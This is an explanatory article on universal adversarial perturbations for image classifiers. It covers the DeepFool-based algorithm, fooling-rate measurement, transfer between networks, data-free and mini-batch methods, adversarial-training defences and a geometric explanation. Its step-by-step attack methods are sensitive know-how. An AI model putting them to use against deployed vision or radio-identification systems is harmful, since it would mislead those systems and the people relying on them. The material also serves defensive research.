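# Universal adversarial perturbations, from the DeepFool-based algorithm to methods that need no training data

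## What a universal perturbation is and how it is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes, faint enough to be hard to see, that changes an image classifier's answer on most photographs. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "sea lion" or "mixing bowl". *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the best classifiers of the time and gave an algorithm for finding them. The algorithm used thousands of photographs from the classifier's own training set. Outsiders seldom have those photographs, so other researchers developed "data-free" methods, which don't need them.

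### From pixels to labels

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. The VGG networks, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. This list is a vector $x$, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Adding a pattern $v$ to the image means adding a second list of the same length to $x$, entry by entry.

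The classifier is a function $\hat{k}$ that maps such points to labels. Most research on universal perturbations concerns convolutional networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over its input and computes a weighted sum at every position, so a filter produces large values wherever the image contains the local shape it matches. A layer's outputs are its activations (VGG first replaces negative values with zero), and they form the input to the next layer.

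After VGG's convolutional layers come three fully connected ones, in which every input bears on every output. The last of them yields one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_{1000}(x)$ for a list of 1,000 labels. A final operation, softmax, turns them into probabilities without changing their order:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad \hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_i z_i(x).$$

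The classifier chooses the label with the highest logit. As an image is gradually changed, its logits change too, and at some point another label's logit becomes the highest. The decision boundary is the surface where the top two logits are equal. The shortest path from an image to that surface meets it at a right angle, and the path's length is the size of the smallest change that can flip the label.

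### One pattern, two conditions

To make an ordinary adversarial perturbation, the attacker uses the network's weights to find a short step that moves one image across a nearby decision boundary, then adds that step to the pixels. Each new image needs a new computation. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes $v$ only once and can then attack a new image with a single addition and no access to the network. Finding $v$ is harder, because the same vector has to move most images across a boundary, and the nearest boundary may lie in a different direction for each one.

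Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated the goal as two conditions on $v$:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, and $\xi$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size the pattern may have. The number $\delta$ is the share of images whose labels the attacker will allow to stay the same, so $\delta = 0.2$ means that the label must change on at least 80% of images. Later papers mostly write $\varepsilon$ for $\xi$, and many use $\delta$ for the pattern itself. The pattern must stay within the budget but need not be the smallest possible, and the conditions do not depend on the true content of the photograph.

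The subscript $p$ says how one measures size. Two norms matter here:

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm limits the total change but allows large changes in a few places. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, each colour value at every pixel can change by at most 10, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 110 to 130. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, such as *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), write this limit as 10/255, about 4% of the range.

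Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. The average image in their test set had an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm. The budgets are still not interchangeable, because a pattern that is +10 or −10 everywhere on a 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 norm of $10\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}880$, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. Fooling rates under one norm are therefore a poor guide to fooling rates under the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the perturbations as "quasi-imperceptible", but they support this with example pictures, not a test with viewers.

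### The test images and the test networks

Nearly every result on universal perturbations uses ImageNet, a very large database of labelled images. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest that used part of this database. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Each image has one true label. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers, including those who study universal perturbations, usually test on the validation images.

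Some attack papers use other datasets in place of ImageNet. PASCAL VOC 2012 has about 21,700 images of 20 kinds of object, and COCO has more than 328,000 images of everyday objects. The papers call these images "unrelated" to ImageNet, meaning that they come from another collection, but their subjects overlap a good deal with ImageNet's. For instance, PASCAL VOC has a class for dogs, and ILSVRC 2012 has 120 classes of dog breeds.

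The networks are a small and ageing set:

- AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters.
- CaffeNet is AlexNet with two steps, pooling and normalisation, in the opposite order, as *Input Fast-Forwarding for Better Deep Learning* (2017) explains.
- VGG-16 and VGG-19 have 16 and 19 layers with weights and use 3-by-3 filters throughout; early tables also include VGG-F, a shallower network.
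- GoogLeNet, the subject of *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside "Inception" modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side.
- ResNet-152, from He, Zhang and colleagues in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), has 152 layers and shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output.

Surveys do not always distinguish AlexNet from CaffeNet. Zhang and colleagues list the original algorithm's 93.3% fooling rate under AlexNet, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it on CaffeNet.

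*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) still tests mainly on five of these networks (AlexNet, the two large VGGs, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152). This keeps results comparable across the years, but the designs date from 2012 to 2015. Some recent work tests other kinds of model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computes universal perturbations against CLIP, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. CLIP models map images and captions into one common space and supply the visual part of many chat systems. They have no fixed label list, so the paper's basic attack tries to move the image away from its original place in that space. A high fooling rate on VGG-16 is evidence about convolutional classifiers, and a separate experiment is needed to show whether it extends to models like CLIP.

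### The fooling rate

The standard score is the fooling rate, the share of test images that receive a different label once the pattern is on them. For $m$ images,

$$\mathrm{FR}(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{k}(x_i+v) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten photographs correctly, and someone then adds a universal perturbation to all ten:

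| Photographs | Label before | Label after | Fooled? | Wrong after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 3 | right | the same | no | no |
| 1 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 1 | wrong | a different wrong label | yes | yes |

Seven labels changed, so the fooling rate is 70%. The error rate rose from 20% to 60%. The two measures treat photographs that the classifier originally got wrong differently. One of these photographs now has its correct label, but it still counts as fooled because its label changed.

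This matters more for less accurate networks than for more accurate ones. AlexNet misclassified 39.7% of test images from the 2010 contest, and changing the labels on those images does no further damage. Some researchers therefore define the fooling rate differently. In *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image recognition, it is the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified, which is five out of eight, or 62.5%, in the example above. The definition needs checking whenever a fooling rate comes from outside the ImageNet work.

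Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defend the usual definition. They argue that the score should measure how much the perturbation changes the network's output, and that a network that performs badly but keeps the same predictions should count as robust. Another practical advantage is that the score can be computed without true labels.

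The fooling rate counts every label change equally. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) describes a photograph that the network first labels "mixing bowl". Some attacks change the label to a similar-looking object, and others change it to "wool" or "viaduct". Because 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, a perturbation can also raise the rate by changing the label from one terrier breed to another.

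When the attacker wants one particular label $t$, the measure is the targeted fooling rate, the share of test images with $\hat{k}(x+v) = t$. This is usually the stricter measure because a change to any other label does not count. Images that already had the label $t$ do count, but in a set of 50,000 photographs with 50 per class, they should add only about 0.1 percentage points.

Random noise changes some predicted labels, so a fooling rate means little without a random baseline. Mopuri and colleagues drew random patterns with every value between −10 and 10 and measured fooling rates from 8.4% on VGG-19 to 12.9% on CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got about 10% on CaffeNet with random vectors of ℓ2 norm 2,000, so a method that reaches 15% is only slightly better than noise.

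### White-box, black-box and transfer

An attacker normally needs the weights of some network, called the source network, to compute a pattern. A white-box result is the pattern's fooling rate on the source network. A black-box result is its fooling rate on a different network, whose weights were not used in the computation, and a pattern that succeeds there is said to transfer. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) calls this second rate, which is computed with the same formula, the transfer fooling rate. The two rates can be close or far apart. In the original experiments, a pattern computed from VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 78.3% of images, the very similar VGG-19 on 73.1%, and CaffeNet on 55.8%.

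The attacker in these "black-box" tests knows more than the term suggests. Mopuri and colleagues point out that, in their own results, the source network and the attacked network were trained on the same dataset. They also hold that a true black-box attacker should lack both the weights and a large set of training images, and they describe the original algorithm's cross-network tests as only "semi white-box". Huang and colleagues also distinguish between attackers who send the target many images and learn from its outputs, and attackers who prepare the pattern on a surrogate and never query the target, which is the case that transfer tests model.

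### What an attacker may hold

Methods differ in what they assume the attacker has, and the differences are easy to miss in a table of fooling rates. The possible holdings are these:

- The weights of at least one trained network. Data-free methods need these as much as any other, because they find the pattern by running a network and following its gradients.
- Images from the training set of the target network, with or without their true labels.
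- Unrelated images, that is, real photographs from another dataset.
- Pixel statistics: the average pixel value of the training images, and the fact that values run from 0 to 255.
- A validation set, meaning images that never enter the optimisation but tell the attacker when to stop or which version of the pattern to keep. This is separate from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, on which researchers compute the final score.

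The validation set is the easiest item to overlook. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 random PASCAL VOC photographs for validation and thought it reasonable to assume that any attacker could find as many. The network's weights also depend on the training images, so a method that uses no photographs still draws on what the network learned from them.

The papers disagree about which of these resources a "data-free" method may use. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses no images in the optimisation. Mopuri and colleagues add the pixel statistics and still call the result data-free. Lee and colleagues describe data-free patterns as coming solely from random noise, without any prior knowledge of the target's dataset. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, prefer the term "data-independent" and exclude only images from the distribution on which the target network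 trained, which allows photographs from any other distribution. The survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise includes in its list of data-free methods one that learned its pattern from photographs in COCO.

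## The DeepFool-based algorithm of 2016–17

The first algorithm for universal perturbations combines many small attacks on single photographs. Each attack uses DeepFool, an older method from the same research group, which searches for the smallest change that alters one image's label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added up these changes over thousands of photographs, repeatedly trimming the sum to keep it within the perturbation budget. The resulting perturbation also changed the labels of most other photographs.

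### DeepFool: the shortest step for one image

To measure how robust a classifier is, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, needed the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's prediction. They began with a case that has an exact solution, in which every logit is a linear function of the pixel values, $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The vector $w_k$ is then the gradient of logit $k$, and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes with one pixel value.

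Let $c$ be the image's current label and $k$ some other label. A step $r$ raises $z_k$ by $w_k \cdot r$ and $z_c$ by $w_c \cdot r$, so label $k$ draws level when

$$(w_k - w_c)\cdot r = |z_k(x) - z_c(x)|.$$

Many steps satisfy this equation. The shortest one points straight along $w_k - w_c$, because any sideways movement adds length without closing the gap. That gives the step and its length:

$$r_k = \frac{|z_k(x)-z_c(x)|}{\|w_k-w_c\|_2^2}\,(w_k-w_c), \qquad \|r_k\|_2 = \frac{|z_k(x)-z_c(x)|}{\|w_k-w_c\|_2}.$$

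DeepFool computes this length for every rival label and steps towards the nearest boundary. That boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring label can be closer if its score catches up faster.

A real network's scores are not linear, so DeepFool treats them as linear only near the current point. It takes the step, recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The steps tend to converge on the boundary, so the method multiplies their sum by 1.02, an overshoot of 2%, to push the image across.

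The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest step. In practice it needed fewer than three rounds per image, and the changes it found were very small, averaging 0.27% of the image's own ℓ2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one step and moves every pixel value by the same amount, needed 3.5% on CaffeNet and 4.7% on GoogLeNet to fool 90% of images. However, it took only 50 milliseconds per image on CaffeNet, compared with 510 for DeepFool.

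### From single steps to one pattern

The universal algorithm takes a set $X$ of images, a budget $\xi$ and a target fooling rate $1-\delta$. It then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty pattern, $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and compare the network's label for $x_i + v$ with its label for $x_i$. If they differ, the pattern already fools this image, so go on to the next one.
3. If they agree, run DeepFool from $x_i + v$. This gives an extra step $\Delta v_i$ that would push this image across its nearest boundary.
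4. Add the step to the pattern. If the sum exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest vector that doesn't: $v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}(v + \Delta v_i)$.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole of $X$. Stop if it has reached $1-\delta$; otherwise make another pass.

The projection $\mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}$ in step 4 depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole vector to length $\xi$ and keeps its direction. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, it clips each entry separately, so 13 becomes 10, −11 becomes −10, and 4 is unchanged. The DeepFool step minimises the ℓ2 norm in both cases, even though DeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version.

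Like the fooling rate, the algorithm needs no true labels, only photographs and the network's own answers to them.

The algorithm also does not track which images it has fooled. A step that changes one image's predicted label can restore an earlier image's original label, and the projection can undo the step just added. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that the outer loop is therefore not guaranteed to converge.

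### A worked example

In a two-pixel example, each image is a pair of values $(x_1, x_2)$, and a classifier scores three labels as $A = x_1$, $B = -x_1$ and $C = x_2$. The set $X$ contains two images, $(1, 0)$ with label A and $(-1, 0)$ with label B.

For the first image, label B is 2 points behind and label C is 1 point behind. The gradient differences are $(-2, 0)$ for B, with length 2, and $(-1, 1)$ for C, with length $\sqrt{2}$. The boundary with B is therefore $2/2 = 1$ away, and the boundary with C is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away. DeepFool steps toward C, the closer of the two, by $\tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (-0.5, 0.5)$. The overshoot lengthens this step to $(-0.51, 0.51)$, which is the pattern after the first image.

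The second image now sits at $(-1.51, 0.51)$ and still has label B, so the algorithm computes a step for it. Label C is again 1 point behind, and the gradient difference is $(1, 1)$. The step is $(0.51, 0.51)$. Adding it changes the pattern to $(0, 1.02)$, because the sideways parts of the two steps cancel and the upward parts add.

| Stage | Pattern $v$ | First image: scores A, B, C | Label | Second image: scores A, B, C | Label |
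|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | A | −1, 1, 0 | B |
| After first step | (−0.51, 0.51) | 0.49, −0.49, 0.51 | C | −1.51, 1.51, 0.51 | B |
| After second step | (0, 1.02) | 1, −1, 1.02 | C | −1, 1, 1.02 | C |
| Second step, ℓ2 budget 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 1, −1, 0.9 | A | −1, 1, 0.9 | B |

Without a tight budget the pattern fools both images, and both end up with label C, although nothing in the algorithm asked for C.

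With an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, the first step fits because its length is about 0.72. The second step brings the pattern's length to 1.02, so the projection shortens it to $(0, 0.9)$, which fools neither image. More passes don't help, because the pattern only shifts back and forth near $(0, 0.9)$, and no pattern shorter than 1 can fool both images. The algorithm has also discarded $(-0.51, 0.51)$, which fit the budget and fooled one of the two images.

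In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) used a variant for audio. It avoids this loss by accepting a step only if the fooling rate on the whole set goes up. In the example, it would have kept the first pattern and rejected the second step. However, it has to check the whole set after every DeepFool run.

### How well the patterns worked

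Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, about ten per class, and computed one pattern for each of six networks. They then tested every pattern on every network with the 50,000 validation images. These are the fooling rates, in per cent, for an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Each row is a source network, and the white-box results are in bold:

| Source network | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
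|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **78.3** | 73.1 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | **77.8** | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | **84.0** | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | **78.9** | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | **93.3** | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | **93.7** |

White-box fooling rates under the ℓ∞ norm ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. With the ℓ2 budget of 2,000, they ranged from 82.0% on GoogLeNet to 90.3% on VGG-16. VGG-16 was therefore the easiest network to fool under ℓ2, though it was nearly the hardest under ℓ∞. The patterns hardly overfitted, since the rates on the 10,000 images used to compute each pattern were at most 2.4 points higher than on the validation images.

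A plain sum of single-image attacks fools far fewer images than the universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested five other vectors scaled to the same ℓ2 norm: random noise, one image's DeepFool step, one image's fast-gradient step, the sum of many single-image steps, and the average ImageNet picture. According to their 2017 conference poster, the best of these fooled 45% of images, and the universal perturbation fooled 85%. So it matters that the algorithm skips images it has already fooled and starts each new step from the current pattern.

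Patterns fool other networks less often than the one they were computed on, but the lowest transfer rate in the table is still 39.2%, while random patterns of the same size fool a network on roughly one image in ten. Patterns computed on the two large VGG networks transfer best. A VGG-16 pattern fools the other five networks on 62% of images on average, compared with 43% for a GoogLeNet pattern, though both work about equally well on their source networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published ready-made patterns along with their code, so an attacker targeting a network of this family could use one without computing it.

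The algorithm needs training photographs, but not all 1.28 million of them. A pattern computed from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, even though at least half of the 1,000 classes had no example among those images. A different method, by Khrulkov and Oseledets, uses the derivatives of the network's inner layers and reached a 60% fooling rate on VGG-19 with 64 images, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

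The exact figures are less certain than the basic finding. *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kühne and Tödtli, 2020) tried to reproduce the ℓ∞ results on five of the networks, again with 10,000 training images and a budget of 10. *Fast-UAP* (Dai and Shu, 2019) reran the original algorithm as a baseline for its own.

| Fooling rate (%) | Original | Kühne and Tödtli | Dai and Shu |
|---|---|---|---|
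| VGG-F, white-box | 93.7 | 90 | – |
| GoogLeNet, white-box | 78.9 | 82 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16, white-box | 78.3 | 59 | 77.3 |
| VGG-19, white-box | 77.8 | 54 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-152, white-box | 84.0 | 73 | – |
| GoogLeNet pattern on VGG-16 | 39.2 | 16 | 20.7 |

Kühne and Tödtli attribute the gaps to settings that the original paper left out, including which trained weights it used, how many passes the reported runs took, and how many rival labels DeepFool considered. Checking all 1,000 labels was too slow for them, but checking more labels generally raised the fooling rate. Their written version of the algorithm also rescales the whole pattern, whereas the original clips each value. If their code also rescaled it, that alone would weaken a pattern under an ℓ∞ budget, because most entries would end up well below the limit of 10.

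Dai and Shu came close to the original rates on both VGG networks, so the high white-box rates look reproducible. The transfer from GoogLeNet does not look reproducible, since both reruns found about half the original rate or less, and 16% is barely higher than the rate for noise.

Because the pattern is a running sum, it can combine steps from two networks. Kühne and Tödtli alternated between GoogLeNet and VGG-16 from image to image. The joint pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 41% of images, compared with 38% for a pattern from VGG-16 alone and 16% for one from GoogLeNet alone. Averaging two finished patterns gave no improvement.

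### Many patterns, few labels

A network has more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the 10,000 images into different orders and got five different patterns for GoogLeNet. They compared the patterns using the normalised inner product, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1. The patterns still looked alike, and they were more closely related than they may seem from that number, because two random vectors with 150,528 entries would typically have an inner product of about 0.003.

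The labels that the images received were much less varied. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew a graph with one node per label and an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if the pattern turned most images of class $i$ into $j$. The graph consisted of separate groups of labels, and in each group nearly all arrows led to a single label, which they called dominant. The part shown on the poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contains household and office objects, such as pillow, quilt, wardrobe, refrigerator, television and window shade.

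DeepFool always moves an image toward the nearest boundary, whichever label lies behind it, so the algorithm was not designed to prefer these labels. The researchers guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and are therefore easy to reach from almost anywhere, but they did not test this.

Vadillo and colleagues studied the effect in a network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes, such as "yes", "stop", "left" and "unknown". They computed ten patterns from 1,200 recordings. In nine of the ten runs, most of the misclassified recordings became "left" or "unknown". They then barred DeepFool from stepping towards "left", and "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs. When they barred both, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. "Up" had dominated only once when no labels were barred. So some labels dominate more readily than others,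 and excluding the most dominant ones doesn't remove the effect.

The same experiment showed a limit on the fooling rate. Recordings already in the dominant class almost never changed label, because the pattern pushed them further into that class. This lowers the fooling rate very little when there are 1,000 classes, but considerably when there are only ten or twelve.

### Training the network against its own patterns

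An obvious defence is to include perturbed images in training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F, the network with the highest fooling rate. They computed ten patterns, then trained the network for five more passes over the data, adding a random pattern to each image with probability one half. For each image, they used the smallest multiple of the pattern that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting than adding the pattern at full strength.

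Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. It fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. They repeated the whole procedure with ten new patterns, and the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. A third round, which appears on their poster, ended at 79%.

The poster's explanation is that universal perturbations are diverse. Ten patterns are a small sample of what the algorithm can produce, and a network can learn to ignore those ten while others still work. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that the patterns stayed fixed while the network changed, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps computing new attacks. Doing the same with universal perturbations would have meant rerunning the algorithm repeatedly during training, and it was much too slow for that.

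### Where the time goes

DeepFool handles one image at a time, and each round needs a gradient for every rival label it considers. On 2015 hardware, it took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet. A pass over 10,000 images could take up to about two hours, though the algorithm saves time by skipping images on which the pattern already fools the network. Each step starts from the pattern the last one left, so the algorithm can't process images in parallel.

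Dai and Shu saw another source of delay in the direction of the steps. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\|a+b\|_2 = \sqrt{\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 + 2\|a\|_2\|b\|_2\cos\theta}.$$

DeepFool's shortest steps point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and the pattern grows slowly to the size the budget allows. In the worked example, two steps of length 0.72 met at a right angle and gave a pattern of length 1.02, whereas two steps in the same direction would have given 1.44.

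Fast-UAP changes one line of the DeepFool-based algorithm. Among the steps that would change the classifier's label for the current image, it picks the one with the smallest angle to the perturbation built so far, even if a shorter step exists. On DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2016, it reached a 60% fooling rate in about 1,500 seconds, compared with 5,100 for the original. On ResNet-50, it needed about 2,500 images to reach the same rate, compared with 6,500 for the original.

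The patterns also fooled more images. Over seven networks, white-box fooling rates rose by 6.6 points on average, and all 42 transfer results improved, by 9.4 points on average. The "9%" in the paper's abstract combines white-box and transfer results. Dai and Shu could not explain why aligned steps fool more images and left that for later work. A longer pattern alone is unlikely to explain it, since they let both algorithms run until the fooling rate stopped rising.

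Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, kept the loop over single images but replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, aimed at one chosen label. This made the attack targeted. The original algorithm could not target a label because DeepFool moves each image toward the nearest decision boundary.

### Replacing DeepFool with mini-batches

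Shafahi and colleagues dropped the idea of adding up boundary crossings. They treated the pattern as something to optimise directly, the way one trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pattern changes:

$$\max_{v}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{\,l(x_i+v),\,\beta\,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p \le \xi.$$

Here $l$ is the cross-entropy loss, which training normally lowers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it grows as that probability falls.

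The cap $\beta$ keeps a few images from dominating the average loss. Without it, the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the optimiser could raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a few images while the rest kept their labels. With $\beta = 9$, an image's loss stops rising once the correct label's probability falls to about 0.0001. On Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, the attack worked better with the cap than without it.

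This method takes a mini-batch, a small random group of images, and computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern. It moves every entry of the pattern by one unit in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the projection to bring the pattern back within its size limit. A graphics processor handles the whole mini-batch at once, and each image needs one gradient instead of DeepFool's repeated comparison of labels. Unlike the DeepFool-based algorithm, this method needs a correct label for each image.

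For the comparison, both methods got the same 5,000 training images, ten passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of validation images with the correct label, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the DeepFool-based pattern | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the mini-batch pattern | 19.8% | 22.5% |
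| Time, DeepFool-based | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, mini-batch | 482 s | 953 s |

The new method was about 20 times faster on GoogLeNet and 6 times faster on VGG-16. It was also stronger, partly because the older algorithm had half as many images as in its original experiments and may have had more to gain from further passes. But later work also found stronger attacks than the DeepFool-based algorithm. In the table that Zhang and colleagues compiled, gradient methods with access to the training images reach 94% to 97% on VGG-16, compared with 78.3% for the DeepFool-based algorithm.

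This speed also made defence worth reconsidering. For each mini-batch, Shafahi and colleagues took one small step to update the pattern and another to update the network's weights, so the network never trained against a fixed set of patterns. This took only twice as much computation as ordinary training. Under universal attacks computed against each network, an ordinary AlexNet had 3.9% accuracy and one trained with this method had 42.0%. The method reduced accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

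*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, though Zhang and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 times as much computation as normal training. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) kept a separate pattern for each true class during training, which gives the network more variety to learn from. An attacker couldn't use such patterns directly, because choosing the right one requires knowing the image's class in advance. The 2016 experiment had stalled because of its method, and networks can learn to resist universal perturbations, though they lose some accuracy.

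### Still in use

The DeepFool-based algorithm is still used, though it is no longer the strongest attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues used it to attack networks that recognise a wireless device by the slight distortions its hardware leaves in the signal. They chose DeepFool for the inner step because it searches effectively for the decision boundary and gives the same pattern every time under the same conditions. The test system distinguished ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for small connected devices.

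In the hardest test, the attacker had never recorded the victim's devices and built the pattern from recordings of ten other transmitters, made months earlier on a different type of network. The pattern also missed the start of each packet, as it would if the attacker first had to detect the transmission. It still made the classifier misidentify the transmitters of 81.7% of packets, with about 1.6% of the signal's power. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. The researchers added the pattern to the classifier's input digitally, not over the air, so a real attack would face further losses.

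When Ma and colleagues increased the power, the success rate rose to 90% and stopped there. The network was now assigning every packet to one of the ten devices, the dominant label, and this was correct for the tenth of the packets that came from that device.

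## Why one pattern can fool a network on so many images

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fools the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fool it on only about 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed that the decision boundary faces similar directions near many different images, so a single perturbation can push many of them across it. Their later work added the boundary's curvature to the explanation.

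Let $r(x)$ be the shortest vector from an image $x$ to the boundary. A random vector in a space of $d$ dimensions is almost at right angles to $r(x)$, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length moves the image towards the boundary. Random noise therefore needs a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r(x)\|_2$, which is roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images. $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390, so the boundary must be only about 50 away. The actual universal perturbation is ten times shorter than the random noise, whereas even the best one would have to be about as long as the noise if the boundary's directions near different images were unrelated.

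### Boundaries that face the same way

The vector $r(x)$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal, the direction in which the boundary faces at that point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $r(x)$ for $n$ validation images, scaled each vector to length 1, and put these unit normals side by side as the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

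The singular values of $N$ measure how much the normals have in common. Writing $n_i$ for the $i$-th column, the largest singular value $s_1$ satisfies

$$s_1^2 = \max_{\|u\|_2=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u\cdot n_i)^2.$$

The vector $u$ that reaches this maximum is the first singular vector, the direction that lines up best with all the normals together. Each later singular value is the same maximum taken over directions at right angles to the earlier singular vectors. Two normals give squared singular values of 1 and 1 if they are at right angles, 1.5 and 0.5 if they are 60° apart, and 2 and 0 if they are parallel. The squares add up to the number of normals, so if the singular values fall quickly, a few directions account for most of that total.

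For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. To check that the shared directions matter for fooling, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, almost four times the rate for ordinary noise. The normals therefore cluster, and the directions they share also work on new images. This also helps to explain why the DeepFool-based algorithm can work with few photographs.

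The subspace doesn't explain the 85% fooling rate. The researchers attribute the gap to their algorithm picking the best direction in the subspace, while a random draw takes any direction. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the algorithm's pattern lies in this subspace.

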